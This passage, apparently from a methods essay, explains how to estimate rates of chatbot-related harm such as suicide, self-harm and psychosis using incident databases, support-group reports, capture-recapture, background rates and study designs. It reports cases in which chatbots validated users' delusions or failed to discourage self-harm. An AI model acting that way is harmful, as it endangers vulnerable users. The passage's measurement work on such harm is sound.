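| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Not distressed | 90,000 | 81,000 | 81 | 1.11 | 90 |

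Without weights, the risk in month 2 is 161 out of 85,000, or 0.19%. With weights, it is 290 out of 100,000, or 0.29%, which is what the risk would have been if nobody had left.

This is correct only if the distressed people who left were no worse off than those who stayed. Suppose the 6,000 who left were heading for a crisis and would have had a 6% risk instead of 2%. The true figure would then be 0.53%, but the study would have recorded the same data, so no statistical test could detect the difference. Howe, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias due to loss to follow up in cohort studies*, recommend planning for this before a study begins, by measuring whatever might cause people both to leave and to come to harm.

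The weights also require that the model for who stays is right and that some people with each kind of history stay. If a company bans every user who writes about a suicide plan, no remaining user can represent the banned users.

It also helps to separate people who quit from people whose outcome is unknown. To estimate the risk per joiner, researchers need weights only to account for people whose data are lost. They don't need them for someone who quit after ten healthy weeks, because they know the person came to no harm while using the chatbot. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart from chat logs alone. If a study records people who stopped writing because of a psychotic episode as having quit, even the Aalen–Johansen estimate will be too low.

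### Best and worst cases

Researchers who don't trust the assumption behind the weights can calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the result. *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices* recommends this for medical devices, where patients may drop out because the device isn't working for them.

 The same paper notes that the data themselves can't reveal whether dropping out was related to a patient's health.

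Suppose 10,000 people start using a chatbot and researchers learn what happened to 7,000 of them over the next year. Of those, 70 came to harm. As with the deleted accounts, the risk for the whole group could be anything from 0.7%, if none of the missing 3,000 came to harm, to 30.7%, if all of them did. Such bounds need no assumptions about the missing people, but *Addressing missing data in randomized clinical trials* warns that they are often too wide to be informative.

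Bounds can still show whether a conclusion depends on what is assumed about people lost to follow-up. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* compares survival between cancer patients whose pain treatment worked and those whose treatment didn't. When lost patients were censored as usual, the P value was 0.13. It was 0.21 if all the lost patients were assumed to have survived the year, and 0.026 if they were all assumed to have died on the day of last contact. The difference in survival is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only under the assumption that they all died.

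Researchers can narrow the range if they can put an upper limit on how many people disappeared for reasons connected with harm. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops this approach for comparisons between treatments. Suppose at most 5% of the missing 3,000 people disappeared for such reasons, and the rest have the same 1% risk as the people whose outcomes are known. That 5% is at most 150 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been harmed, so the overall risk is between about 1.0% and 2.5%.

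The 5% is still a guess, so it would be better to trace some of the missing people. If researchers chose 300 of them at random, traced them all, and found that nine had come to harm, the estimate for all 10,000 joiners would be 1.6%. Sampling error would give a range of roughly 1.1% to 2.4%. That is about as narrow as the range from the 5% limit, and it is based on evidence about the people who left.

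### Harm after quitting

If harm can appear after someone quits, and researchers count it, quitting is a change in exposure rather than a competing event. They have to keep following the person for at least the length of their chosen risk window. They can then estimate separate hazards for current and former users.

The lesson about retention depends on the second hazard. The table keeps the monthly hazard at 0.001 during use and varies it after quitting.

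| Monthly hazard after quitting | 12-month risk, quitting hazard 0.10 | 12-month risk, quitting hazard 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70% | 1.06% |
| 0.0002 | 0.80% | 1.09% |
| 0.001 | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 0.003 | 2.17% | 1.45% |

If quitting removes most of the danger, the product that retains users longer still harms more of them. If former users face the same danger as current ones, retention makes no difference and everyone's risk is 1.19%. This could happen because the damage lasts or because the chatbot never caused the harm. In the last row, people are worse off after leaving, perhaps because they had come to depend on the chatbot, so the product that loses users faster has the higher total.

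A company that stops counting cases when people close their accounts would report the figures in the top row, no matter which row was true. If the bottom row were true, the company would miss two thirds of the cases at the higher quitting rate.

### Harm that recurs

All the estimates so far include only a person's first harm, so someone who self-harms six times counts the same as someone who self-harms once.

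To count every episode, researchers keep people in the study after their first harm. For each month, they divide the number of episodes by the number of people still using the chatbot, including those harmed before, and multiply the result by the share of joiners who haven't quit or died. Adding up the monthly results gives the average number of episodes per joiner, which isn't a risk because it can exceed one.

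Suppose that in the retention example, people who have harmed themselves once do so again at a rate of 0.05 a month for as long as they use the chatbot. In a year, 100,000 joiners have about 860 episodes at the higher quitting rate, 170 of them repeats, and about 1,370 at the lower rate, 310 of them repeats. Keeping users longer therefore raises the number of people harmed by 53% and the number of repeat episodes by 82%. The confidence interval should treat each person's episodes as related, because a few people may account for many of them.

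## Estimating rates from incident reports

Incident reports cover only harm that someone noticed, blamed on a chatbot and told others about. Unlike a study that follows people from their first session, they leave out users who were not harmed. To estimate a rate from them, we need to know how many cases of harm they miss and how many people used the chatbot.

Collectors of incident reports also differ in what they count as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses, so a database built on it would hold more incidents than one limited to injuries.

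### What gets recorded

Four kinds of record supply most of the public evidence on chatbot harms.

| Source | What enters | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Events that contributors find, mostly in the news, and editors accept | Harms that nobody wrote about |
| OECD monitor | News events that AI models classify as incidents or hazards | The same harms, though it may count one event several times |
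| Lawsuits | Allegations from people with a lawyer and some evidence | Private settlements and people who can't or won't sue |
| Support-group forms | Accounts from people who found the group | People who have never heard of it or don't think they were harmed |

The editors of the AI Incident Database record public allegations without deciding whether they are true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to describe a specific event or traceable episode in which the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A false or offensive chatbot reply isn't enough without a consequence, such as psychological injury or someone acting on bad advice. If a family sues over a death already in the database, editors add the lawsuit to the existing entry, so the count doesn't change.

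These rules prevent a lot of double counting, but they make sudden harms more likely to be recorded than gradual ones. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year may never experience a specific event that a journalist could report. The database also relies on few people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so a change in what a few dozen of them read could look like a change in harm.

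The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system in which language models sort news events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The system adds new articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, despite a check for similar entries. A death in March, a lawsuit over it in June and a settlement in October could therefore be counted as three incidents.

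By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. Its entries for 1 December include a lawsuit alleging that the chatbot Grok generated sexual images of children, but also a forecast of collapsing asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. According to the site, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share isn't a harm rate, because more news about product launches would lower it even if the same number of people were harmed.

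Lawsuits contain more detail than news stories, often including long extracts from chat logs. But a family that never sees the dead person's chats won't know there is anything to sue over, and a dispute that settles before anyone files suit leaves no public record.

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a case must pass to appear in a public database. The table applies invented pass rates to two kinds of harm.

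| Filter | A teenager's suicide | An adult's dependence on a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone detects the harm | 100% | 20% |
| They connect it to the chatbot | 20% | 50% |
| A record exists and survives | 80% | 50% |
| Someone reports it | 30% | 5% |
| The database picks up the report | 50% | 10% |
| It fits the database's definition | 100% | 50% |
| **Reporting probability** | **2.4%** | **0.0125%** |

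With these figures, each recorded suicide represents about 42 that occurred, and each recorded case of dependence represents 8,000. If coroners began checking phones for chatbot conversations and the 20% in the second row rose to 40%, the number of recorded suicides would double even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

### The Human Line Project reports

Support groups hear about cases that never reach a newspaper or a court. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) analysed reports that one such group, the Human Line Project, collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers, led from King's College London, used the 185 of 237 submissions that were detailed enough. People who said they had been harmed wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the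 other 90.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. The researchers couldn't verify any diagnosis, and paired raters initially agreed about delusions only 71% of the time (kappa = 0.52).

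The 55.1% is a share of the people who filled in the form, so it doesn't mean that over half of chatbot users, or even of users who come to harm, develop delusions. People with delusions may be especially likely to find a group known for helping with them. The form for friends and relatives also lists delusions and psychosis among the harms to tick, which makes them more likely to be reported than a harm that respondents would have to think of themselves.

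The results also depend on who fills in the form. Isolation appears in 84% of second-hand reports but only 31% of first-hand ones. The form asks friends and relatives directly about isolation, and they may notice it sooner than the person who has withdrawn. They may also report mainly the most severe cases. Of the 13 reports about minors, 12 came from the minors themselves. A group that collected only second-hand reports would therefore have found isolation in a larger share of cases and missed nearly all the reports about minors.

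Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and state that the study wasn't intended to estimate prevalence or establish cause. The reports can't be used to estimate prevalence because nobody knows what fraction of cases reach the Human Line Project. ChatGPT features in 126 of the reports and had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, which gives roughly 0.14 reports per million users. If one case in a hundred was reported, the true figure would be 14 per million. If one in ten thousand was, it would be 1,400 per million.

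Only 64 of the 185 reports gave a length of chatbot use, and the median among them was 12 months. The researchers suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, which is plausible, but the median is weak evidence for it. Most reports are missing a length of use, and we would also need to know how long unharmed users had been using the same chatbots. If their median was also 12 months, the result would fit a risk that stays constant over time.

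### From database matches to millions of conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a trend in chatbot responses to self-harm by combining incident databases with company figures. They started with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subjects, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count and T is the timeframe.

In this case study, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event occurs when the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who frames the question this way must choose a denominator before counting anything.

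| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count assigned to those matches | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Modelled conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Modelled conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million |

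The harm count in the second row is so high because of two *composite* stories, which describe a pattern rather than a single event. One assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The other was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Judged by the study's own question, that statement measures the opportunity for harm rather than harmful replies.

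Duplicates cause a similar problem in the OECD data. After removing them and the composite stories, Mengesha and colleagues had three cases left from 77 matches.

They treat the database counts as a lower limit on harm and note that both the counts and the modelled estimates rise. This agreement is weaker support for the estimates than it seems, because the model relies on the same OpenAI statement that inflated the count. The individual cases are more independent, but there are too few to measure the increase precisely. They rose from two to six, which exactly matches the estimated threefold growth in exposure, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 30.

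The framework assigns each trend one of four labels or marks it "Unclassifiable". "Mitigating" means that exposure is rising while harm per unit of exposure falls, and "Escalating" means that both are rising. The researchers treated each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many possible values. The simulations gave 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

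Harm per conversation fell and exposure rose in about 82% of simulations, but Mitigating gets a weight of 58.6% because the method moves weight to Unclassifiable when the simulations disagree about the direction of a trend. The weights depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements. With a factor of three for harm and two for exposure, the same formulas give Mitigating about 34% and Unclassifiable about 54%.

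A more serious problem is that the fall in harm per conversation, from 60% to 33%, comes from OpenAI's test results. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by ChatGPT's failure rate in those tests (about 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8%), so dividing by exposure just returns an average of the three rates. The conclusion therefore depends on whether ordinary conversations improved as much as the test scores did.

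Because OpenAI tested deliberately difficult conversations, the failure rates in ordinary ones could be very different. If ChatGPT failed in 6% of ordinary conversations about self-harm in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, the trend would be the same, but there would have been 240,000 harmful responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025 instead of millions. If the failure rate in ordinary conversations fell only from 3% to 2.8%, the test scores would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

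Some evidence supports the downward trend in the test figures. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and updated model cut bad responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic, close to the 60% fall between the last two test figures (from 20% to 8%). But this is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't cover the earlier, larger drop from 60% to 20%.

OpenAI's definition of failure may also be too broad for the question. A reply can fall short of the company's standards, for instance by omitting a crisis hotline, without encouraging self-harm, so the numerator could include many replies that did no harm.

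The exposure estimate also applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every month and every chatbot. If people became more willing to discuss suicide with chatbots, exposure grew by more than threefold. The analysis also applies the same failure rates to every chatbot, including Character.AI, whose monthly users grew from 28 million to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. If companion apps did not improve as ChatGPT did, the overall fall in harm per conversation was smaller than estimated. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate analyses for such apps and for teenagers.

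### How well press reports track real crashes

California's mandatory reports on self-driving cars provide a rare way to check press-based records against better data. Abraham and colleagues compared the mandatory reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which drew on 565 press reports from July 2014 to February 2025.

The press series tracked the official one poorly. From 2019 on, the database had up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

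The researchers also used each series separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). The researchers detected five sudden shifts in level in the official data and three in the press data, and only two coincided.

Part of the mismatch arises because the two sources cover different incidents. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, which a human must supervise. Small monthly counts also limit the correlation. If there were ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered a random 8% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4 even though the coverage was unbiased. The observed 0.12 is well below that, but press coverage may track collisions better over several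 years than from month to month.

The database lists 39 incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, when California's test cars drove 23.4 million miles. Dividing the two gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, but this isn't the rate for any actual fleet because some of the incidents happened outside California.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts need to interpret the incident data. They read the reports themselves and identified three turning points in California, including the arrival of the company Cruise in 2022 and its departure in 2023. This is encouraging, but the test wasn't blind because they had already seen the official data.

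Mandatory crash reports make harm rates much easier to estimate. In a separate case study, Mengesha and colleagues used federal records of 537 self-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated miles rose faster than crashes, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The researchers gave Mitigating a weight of 91%, compared with 58.6% for chatbots and self-harm, mainly because they trusted the crash counts to within 10%. Chatbot harms are also harder to see than crashes, so press coverage of them could be even less reliable than it was for cars.

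### Correcting for late reports

Reports of self-driving incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the incident, though a few very late reports raised that average. In Abraham and colleagues' fitted delay model, half of reports arrive within about 17 days and 82% within six months, but 12% take more than a year.

Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. *Nowcasting* corrects for this by estimating how many reports are still to come:

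corrected count = reports so far ÷ share of reports that normally arrive by now

Under the fitted model, about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days of the incident. If a database has six incidents that happened 30 days ago, the corrected count is six divided by 0.59, or about ten.

An incident from last month can appear in the data only if someone reported it within a month, so the recent incidents in the data all have short reporting delays. An analyst who averages the delays seen so far will underestimate them and correct too little for incidents not yet reported. Statistical methods can allow for this if the pattern of delays is stable.

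For chatbots, it may not be. Some deaths become public within days, and others only when a family files a lawsuit a year or more later. Delays also differ by type of harm. In the same study, the median delay after 2021 was one day for incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). A correction based on deepfake delays would not account for most late reports of psychological harm.

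Reporting delays can make harm appear to decline, and may have done so in the Human Line Project data. Among the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most gave the second or third quarter of 2025. Someone harmed in December 2025 had at most two months to recover enough to write, find the form and fill it in before data collection ended. The data would therefore include fewer cases from late 2025 even if just as many people were being harmed. The cluster also overlaps with changes to ChatGPT, and dates alone can't separate the effect of those changes from that of reporting delays.

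Nowcasting estimates how many cases people will eventually report. It can't include the ones that nobody ever will.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of those missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. If there are few, the population must be large.

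Suppose lawsuits identify 60 people harmed by a chatbot, a support group identifies 40, and 12 people are on both lists. That makes 88 different people. The support group found 12 of the 60 people in the lawsuits, or a fifth. If it found a fifth of all cases, its 40 represent about 200. Chapman's formula, which reduces the bias in small samples, gives a slightly lower figure:

estimated cases = (60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

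So about 103 cases are on neither list. The 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 117 to 265.

Estimating the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list doesn't affect someone's chance of being on the other. With chatbot harms, it often will, because a lawyer may send clients to a support group, or the group may help people find a lawyer. If there are 400 cases, two independent lists of 60 and 40 people would share about six. If referrals raise the overlap to 12, the estimate is 191, less than half the true number.

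Differences between cases cause the same error. A teenager's death is more likely to appear on both lists than an adult's job loss, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high, for example if lawyers tell their clients not to speak to anyone else.

The two incident databases would be a poor choice for this method. Mengesha and colleagues think their sources probably overlap substantially, since both depend on news. Lawsuits and hospital records would be better, because a hospital admission doesn't depend on press coverage. With a third list, researchers could model some of the dependence between the others, but they still couldn't count people who had no chance of appearing on any list, such as someone whose family and doctors never learn about the chatbot.

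Researchers also need to identify people who appear on both lists, which conflicts with privacy. The Human Line Project removed identifying details before it shared its reports with King's College London, so the researchers couldn't reliably match the reports with lawsuits. Missed matches inflate the estimate. In the example, finding only eight of the 12 shared cases would raise the estimate from 191 to about 277.

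### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators receive many reports of side effects without knowing how many cases went unreported. They look for problems partly by checking whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. These *disproportionality* measures could also work for chatbots. The reports here are invented.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms | Total |
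| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot F | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Delusions make up 30% of F's reports and 10% of reports about the other chatbots. The *proportional reporting ratio* is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. The *reporting odds ratio* divides the ratio of delusions to other harms in F's reports by the same ratio for the other chatbots, (30/70) ÷ (40/360), which gives 3.9. Neither calculation uses the number of users. Both ratios would stay the same if F's users were twice as likely to report every kind of harm.

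A proportional reporting ratio of 3 is a good reason to investigate F, but it doesn't mean that F's users are three times as likely to develop delusions, because the ratio also depends on what else people report. If a scandal over sexual images then brings in 200 more reports about F, delusions fall to 10% of its total, the ratio drops to 1, and the warning disappears, although the number of delusion reports hasn't changed. A chatbot that caused every kind of harm at ten times the usual rate would also have a ratio of 1.

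The US Food and Drug Administration warns that its database of side-effect reports can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The agency doesn't receive a report for every case, and publicity and a drug's time on the market affect how many it receives. A report also doesn't establish that the drug caused the problem. The same limits apply to chatbot incident reports, and drug regulators at least receive reports from manufacturers and doctors as well as from the public.

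### When publicity brings in reports

News coverage can increase reports even as the danger falls. In October 2023, Cruise stopped operating its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in official records dropped to almost zero, but Abraham and colleagues found that press-based incidents rose slightly over the following six months because the suspension itself attracted coverage. An analyst using only the press data might have wrongly concluded that the suspension increased the danger.

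TIME reported that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributed part of the rise to increased media attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain visibility while others decline or come and go. Reports about child safety could therefore overtake those about privacy in the databases simply because editors became more interested in child safety.

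One possible correction is to include a measure of public attention, such as the number of Google searches, in a statistical model of incident counts. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes, although the link between searches and incidents wasn't statistically significant. The adjustment can also hide a real increase in harm. If a faulty chatbot update harms thousands of people, searches will rise too, and the model may attribute the additional incidents to publicity.

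The dates when harms began offer a better check. Suppose reports to a support group jump from 20 to 100 a month after a television documentary. If the extra cases began at many different times over the past two years, the documentary probably prompted people to report old harms. If nearly all began in the past few weeks, a real increase is more likely, although people may find recent events easier to remember and date. The group would need to ask everyone when the harm began, and fewer than half of the Human Line Project reports gave a month and year.

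## Separating chatbot-caused harm from the background rate

If a billion people used a chatbot for a year and it had no effect on any of them, about 89,000 would still die by suicide, or 1,700 a week. This estimate uses the World Health Organization's global rate of 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people in 2021, quoted in the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so we should expect many of them to die by suicide, some after writing to ChatGPT about it, even if the chatbot makes nothing worse.

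The *background rate* is the rate at which the same harm would occur in the same people without the chatbot. Nobody can observe it directly, because a person can't both use and not use a chatbot during the same period. Researchers have to estimate it from other people or from other periods of the same people's lives.

### Expected counts and excess rates

The usual starting point is the number of cases that would occur if users had the same risk as the general population:

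expected cases = sum over all groups of (person-years in the group × background rate in the group)

The *standardised incidence ratio* is the observed number of cases divided by the expected number. The *excess rate* is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by person-years.

The groups can be based on age, sex or country. This example uses an invented service with users in two regions, and takes WHO suicide rates from *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (Global Issues, 2025).

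| Region | Person-years of use | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected suicides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 60 million | 10.1 | 6,060 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 40 million | 4.0 | 1,600 |
| Total | 100 million | | 7,660 |

Suppose 8,900 users die by suicide. An analyst who applied the global rate of 8.9 per 100,000 person-years would expect 8,900 deaths and find no excess. With the regional rates, observed deaths are 1.16 times the expected number, and the excess rate is 1.24 per 100,000 person-years.

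Age matters at least as much. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and very few of them die by suicide. Leaving them out raises the global rate from about 9 to about 12 per 100,000, so we would expect about 120,000 suicides a year among a billion users aged 15 and over, rather than 89,000.

Mental illness is harder to adjust for because companies rarely know which users have a diagnosis. Suppose people with severe mental illness have ten times the suicide rate of everyone else (an invented figure), and make up 2% of the population but 5% of users. The suicide rate among users would then be 23% higher than in the population, even if the chatbot had no effect.

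The background figures are uncertain. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, 97 of the 183 countries in its estimates lack good enough death records, so WHO relies on modelling for about 61% of the world's suicides. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or deaths of unknown cause. If a chatbot raised the suicide rate of a billion average users by 1%, about 890 more people would die each year, but no comparison with WHO's figures could detect the increase. The global rate itself fell by about 1% between 2019 and 2021.

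WHO's latest estimates stop at 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so they are out of date. More recent population rates include chatbot users, so comparing users with the general population understates the chatbot's effect. If 60% of people use a chatbot that raises their risk by 50%, the population's rate rises by 30%, and the comparison gives a ratio of only 1.15 instead of 1.5.

### Psychosis in chats and in clinics

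In pooled studies of adults, the incidence of psychotic disorders was 26.6 per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, a billion users would have about 266,000 first episodes a year, or 5,100 a week, even if chatbots had no effect.

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% implies a much higher incidence than the pooled estimate. If each visible episode lasts four weeks, the figure converts to about 730 new episodes per 100,000 person-years, which is 27 times the pooled estimate. If each lasts 26 weeks, it converts to about 135, or five times the pooled estimate.

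Existing illness could explain most of the gap, because the pooled estimate counts only first diagnoses, while OpenAI's percentage includes people who have been ill for years. Roughly one person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any given time. If ChatGPT's users are typical and about one in six of those with a disorder show signs in a given week, existing cases alone could account for OpenAI's 0.07%.

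The two figures also cover different conditions. OpenAI's includes all mania, while the pooled estimate includes mania only when the person is also psychotic. Some of the 0.07% could also be false alarms, because a sign in a chat isn't a diagnosis.

Even among studies that count only diagnoses, those using registers of a whole population reported rates of psychoses not tied to a mood disorder almost ten times as high as those counting people when they first contacted a service. Rates also vary by place. Healio (2017) reports a study in which incidence ranged from 6 per 100,000 person-years in Santiago, Spain, to 46.1 in Paris, after adjustment for age, sex and ethnic minority status. Rates were highest in men aged 18 to 24, so a chatbot popular with young men in big cities would have a high background rate among its users.

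A fairer test would take users with no earlier diagnosis, count their first diagnoses in medical records, and compare the total with the number expected for people of the same age and sex in the same place. The result would still depend on who chooses to use chatbots.

### Distressed people seek out chatbots

People who take antidepressants have a higher suicide rate than people who don't, partly because depression is the reason for taking them. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. The same thing can happen with a chatbot. If people turn to it because they are in distress, its users can have a higher suicide rate than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

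| Group | Share of population | Share who use the chatbot | Cases per 100,000 person-years, users and non-users alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | 10% | 60% | 100 |
| Not distressed | 90% | 20% | 5 |

Users have 29 cases per 100,000 person-years and non-users have 10, so the chatbot appears to almost triple the risk.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, depending on the survey. It also notes that hardly any estimates exist for people already in treatment, the group for whom researchers most need them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and finds that problematic chatbot use correlates with mental health symptoms. This correlation would appear whether the chatbots caused the symptoms or the symptoms led people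 to use chatbots.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis (UCSF, 2026). Heavy use could be a symptom, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could bring on psychosis sooner, or make it worse, in people who would have become ill anyway.

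Even with a full chat log, it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot caused harm or the harm would have happened anyway. Sarma's colleagues treated a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She had barely slept for days, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. According to the case report, *You're Not Crazy*, she went back to ChatGPT after recovering and found its newer model much harder to manipulate. Her later trouble followed another period of little sleep. I think the chat log is some evidence that the chatbot fed her delusion, but it can't show whether she would have become delusional without the chatbot.

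*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors in the patient's deterioration but not the primary cause.

Sarma's third possibility is also a problem for excess rates. Suppose a chatbot brings forward 1,000 first episodes a year by six months each. The yearly total rises in the first year and then returns to its old level, so the excess falls to zero even though 1,000 people a year are still falling ill early. If a chatbot makes an episode more severe, the number of new cases doesn't change.

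### Harms a chatbot prevents

A chatbot may also talk someone out of suicide or persuade them to see a doctor. The number of cases among users is therefore

observed cases = background cases + caused cases − prevented cases

If there were 89,000 background suicides, and a chatbot caused 3,000 more and prevented 4,000, the total would be 88,000. The standardised ratio would be 0.99, and the 3,000 deaths could not be detected from it. Incident reports can include suicides the chatbot caused but miss those it prevented, because families report only suicides that happened.

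*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health, may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, but it calls the evidence preliminary. We also can't infer from lower symptom scores how many suicides a chatbot prevents, and a general chatbot may not have the same effect as one built around therapy exercises. Morrin and colleagues accept that many benefits are real but warn about the minority who deteriorate.

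A chatbot could help users on average while harming those prone to psychosis. Estimating the two effects separately requires enough cases in the vulnerable group and a way to identify its members before they come to harm.

The size of either effect also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Someone without ChatGPT might call a friend, search the web or open another chatbot. A court deciding whether a company should have built a safer product needs to compare the chatbot with that product, while a parent deciding whether to allow chatbots at all needs to compare it with having no chatbot.

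### Designs that could identify an effect

Four designs try to get around the fact that users differ from non-users.

| Design | Comparison | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-controlled case series | Periods of heavy and light use in the same person | Dates of use and dates of harm, for harmed people only |
| Staggered release | Groups that receive a new model earlier and later | Release dates, and harm in each group before and after |
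| Randomised change | Users assigned at random to two versions | The assignments, and harm in both groups |
| Linked records | Users and similar people who use the chatbot less or not at all | Chat use and medical history for the same people |

Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker (2016), in *Self controlled case series methods*, present the first of these as an alternative to standard study designs. Suppose 200 people enter hospital with psychosis during a year, and each had four weeks of heavy chatbot use and 48 other weeks. If the timing were random, about 15 admissions would fall in the heavy weeks. If 40 do, then

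relative incidence = (40 ÷ 4) ÷ (160 ÷ 48) = 3.0

with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 4.2. Because each person serves as their own comparison, anything that stays constant over the year, such as genes or a difficult childhood, cancels out. The study also needs no data on unharmed users.

Factors that change at the same time as chatbot use, like the lost sleep in the San Francisco case, don't cancel out. The method also assumes that the harm doesn't affect later use or cut observation short. A hospital admission usually interrupts use, and a suicide ends both use and observation. The worst problem is probably that emerging mania can keep someone up all night chatting in the two weeks before admission, which would produce a ratio of 3 even if the chatting had no effect. Researchers can exclude those two weeks, but a delusion may have been building for much longer. The design works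 best for sudden harms after short exposures.

A release date is a better measure of exposure than hours of use because the company chooses it, rather than the user. In an invented example, a company releases a new model in half of its countries in March and in the rest in June. Admissions per 100,000 user-weeks rise from 2.0 before March to 2.6 between March and June in the early countries, and from 3.0 to 3.2 over the same periods in the late ones. If admissions in both groups would have risen by 0.2 without the new model, the model accounts for the other 0.4 of the 0.6 rise in the early countries. This method is called *difference-in-differences*.

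The comparison fails if the early countries would have seen a larger rise anyway, for example because the company launched first where use was growing fastest. A three-month gap also captures only harms that develop within three months. And if the release makes the news, doctors in the early countries may start asking about chatbots and record more cases.

Randomising users avoids the first of these problems. Companies already show different versions to randomly chosen users to see which one people prefer, but they lack the harm data. Like the trial of extra break reminders, a trial to detect a 10% rise in suicides would have to be very large. It would need to follow about 18.5 million people in each group for a year. Finding the deaths would require national death records from many countries.

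A company couldn't ethically test a version it expected to be more dangerous, but it could release a safer one to a random half of users first. This trial would measure the difference in harm between the two versions, but it wouldn't show whether both are worse than no chatbot.

### What health records have shown so far

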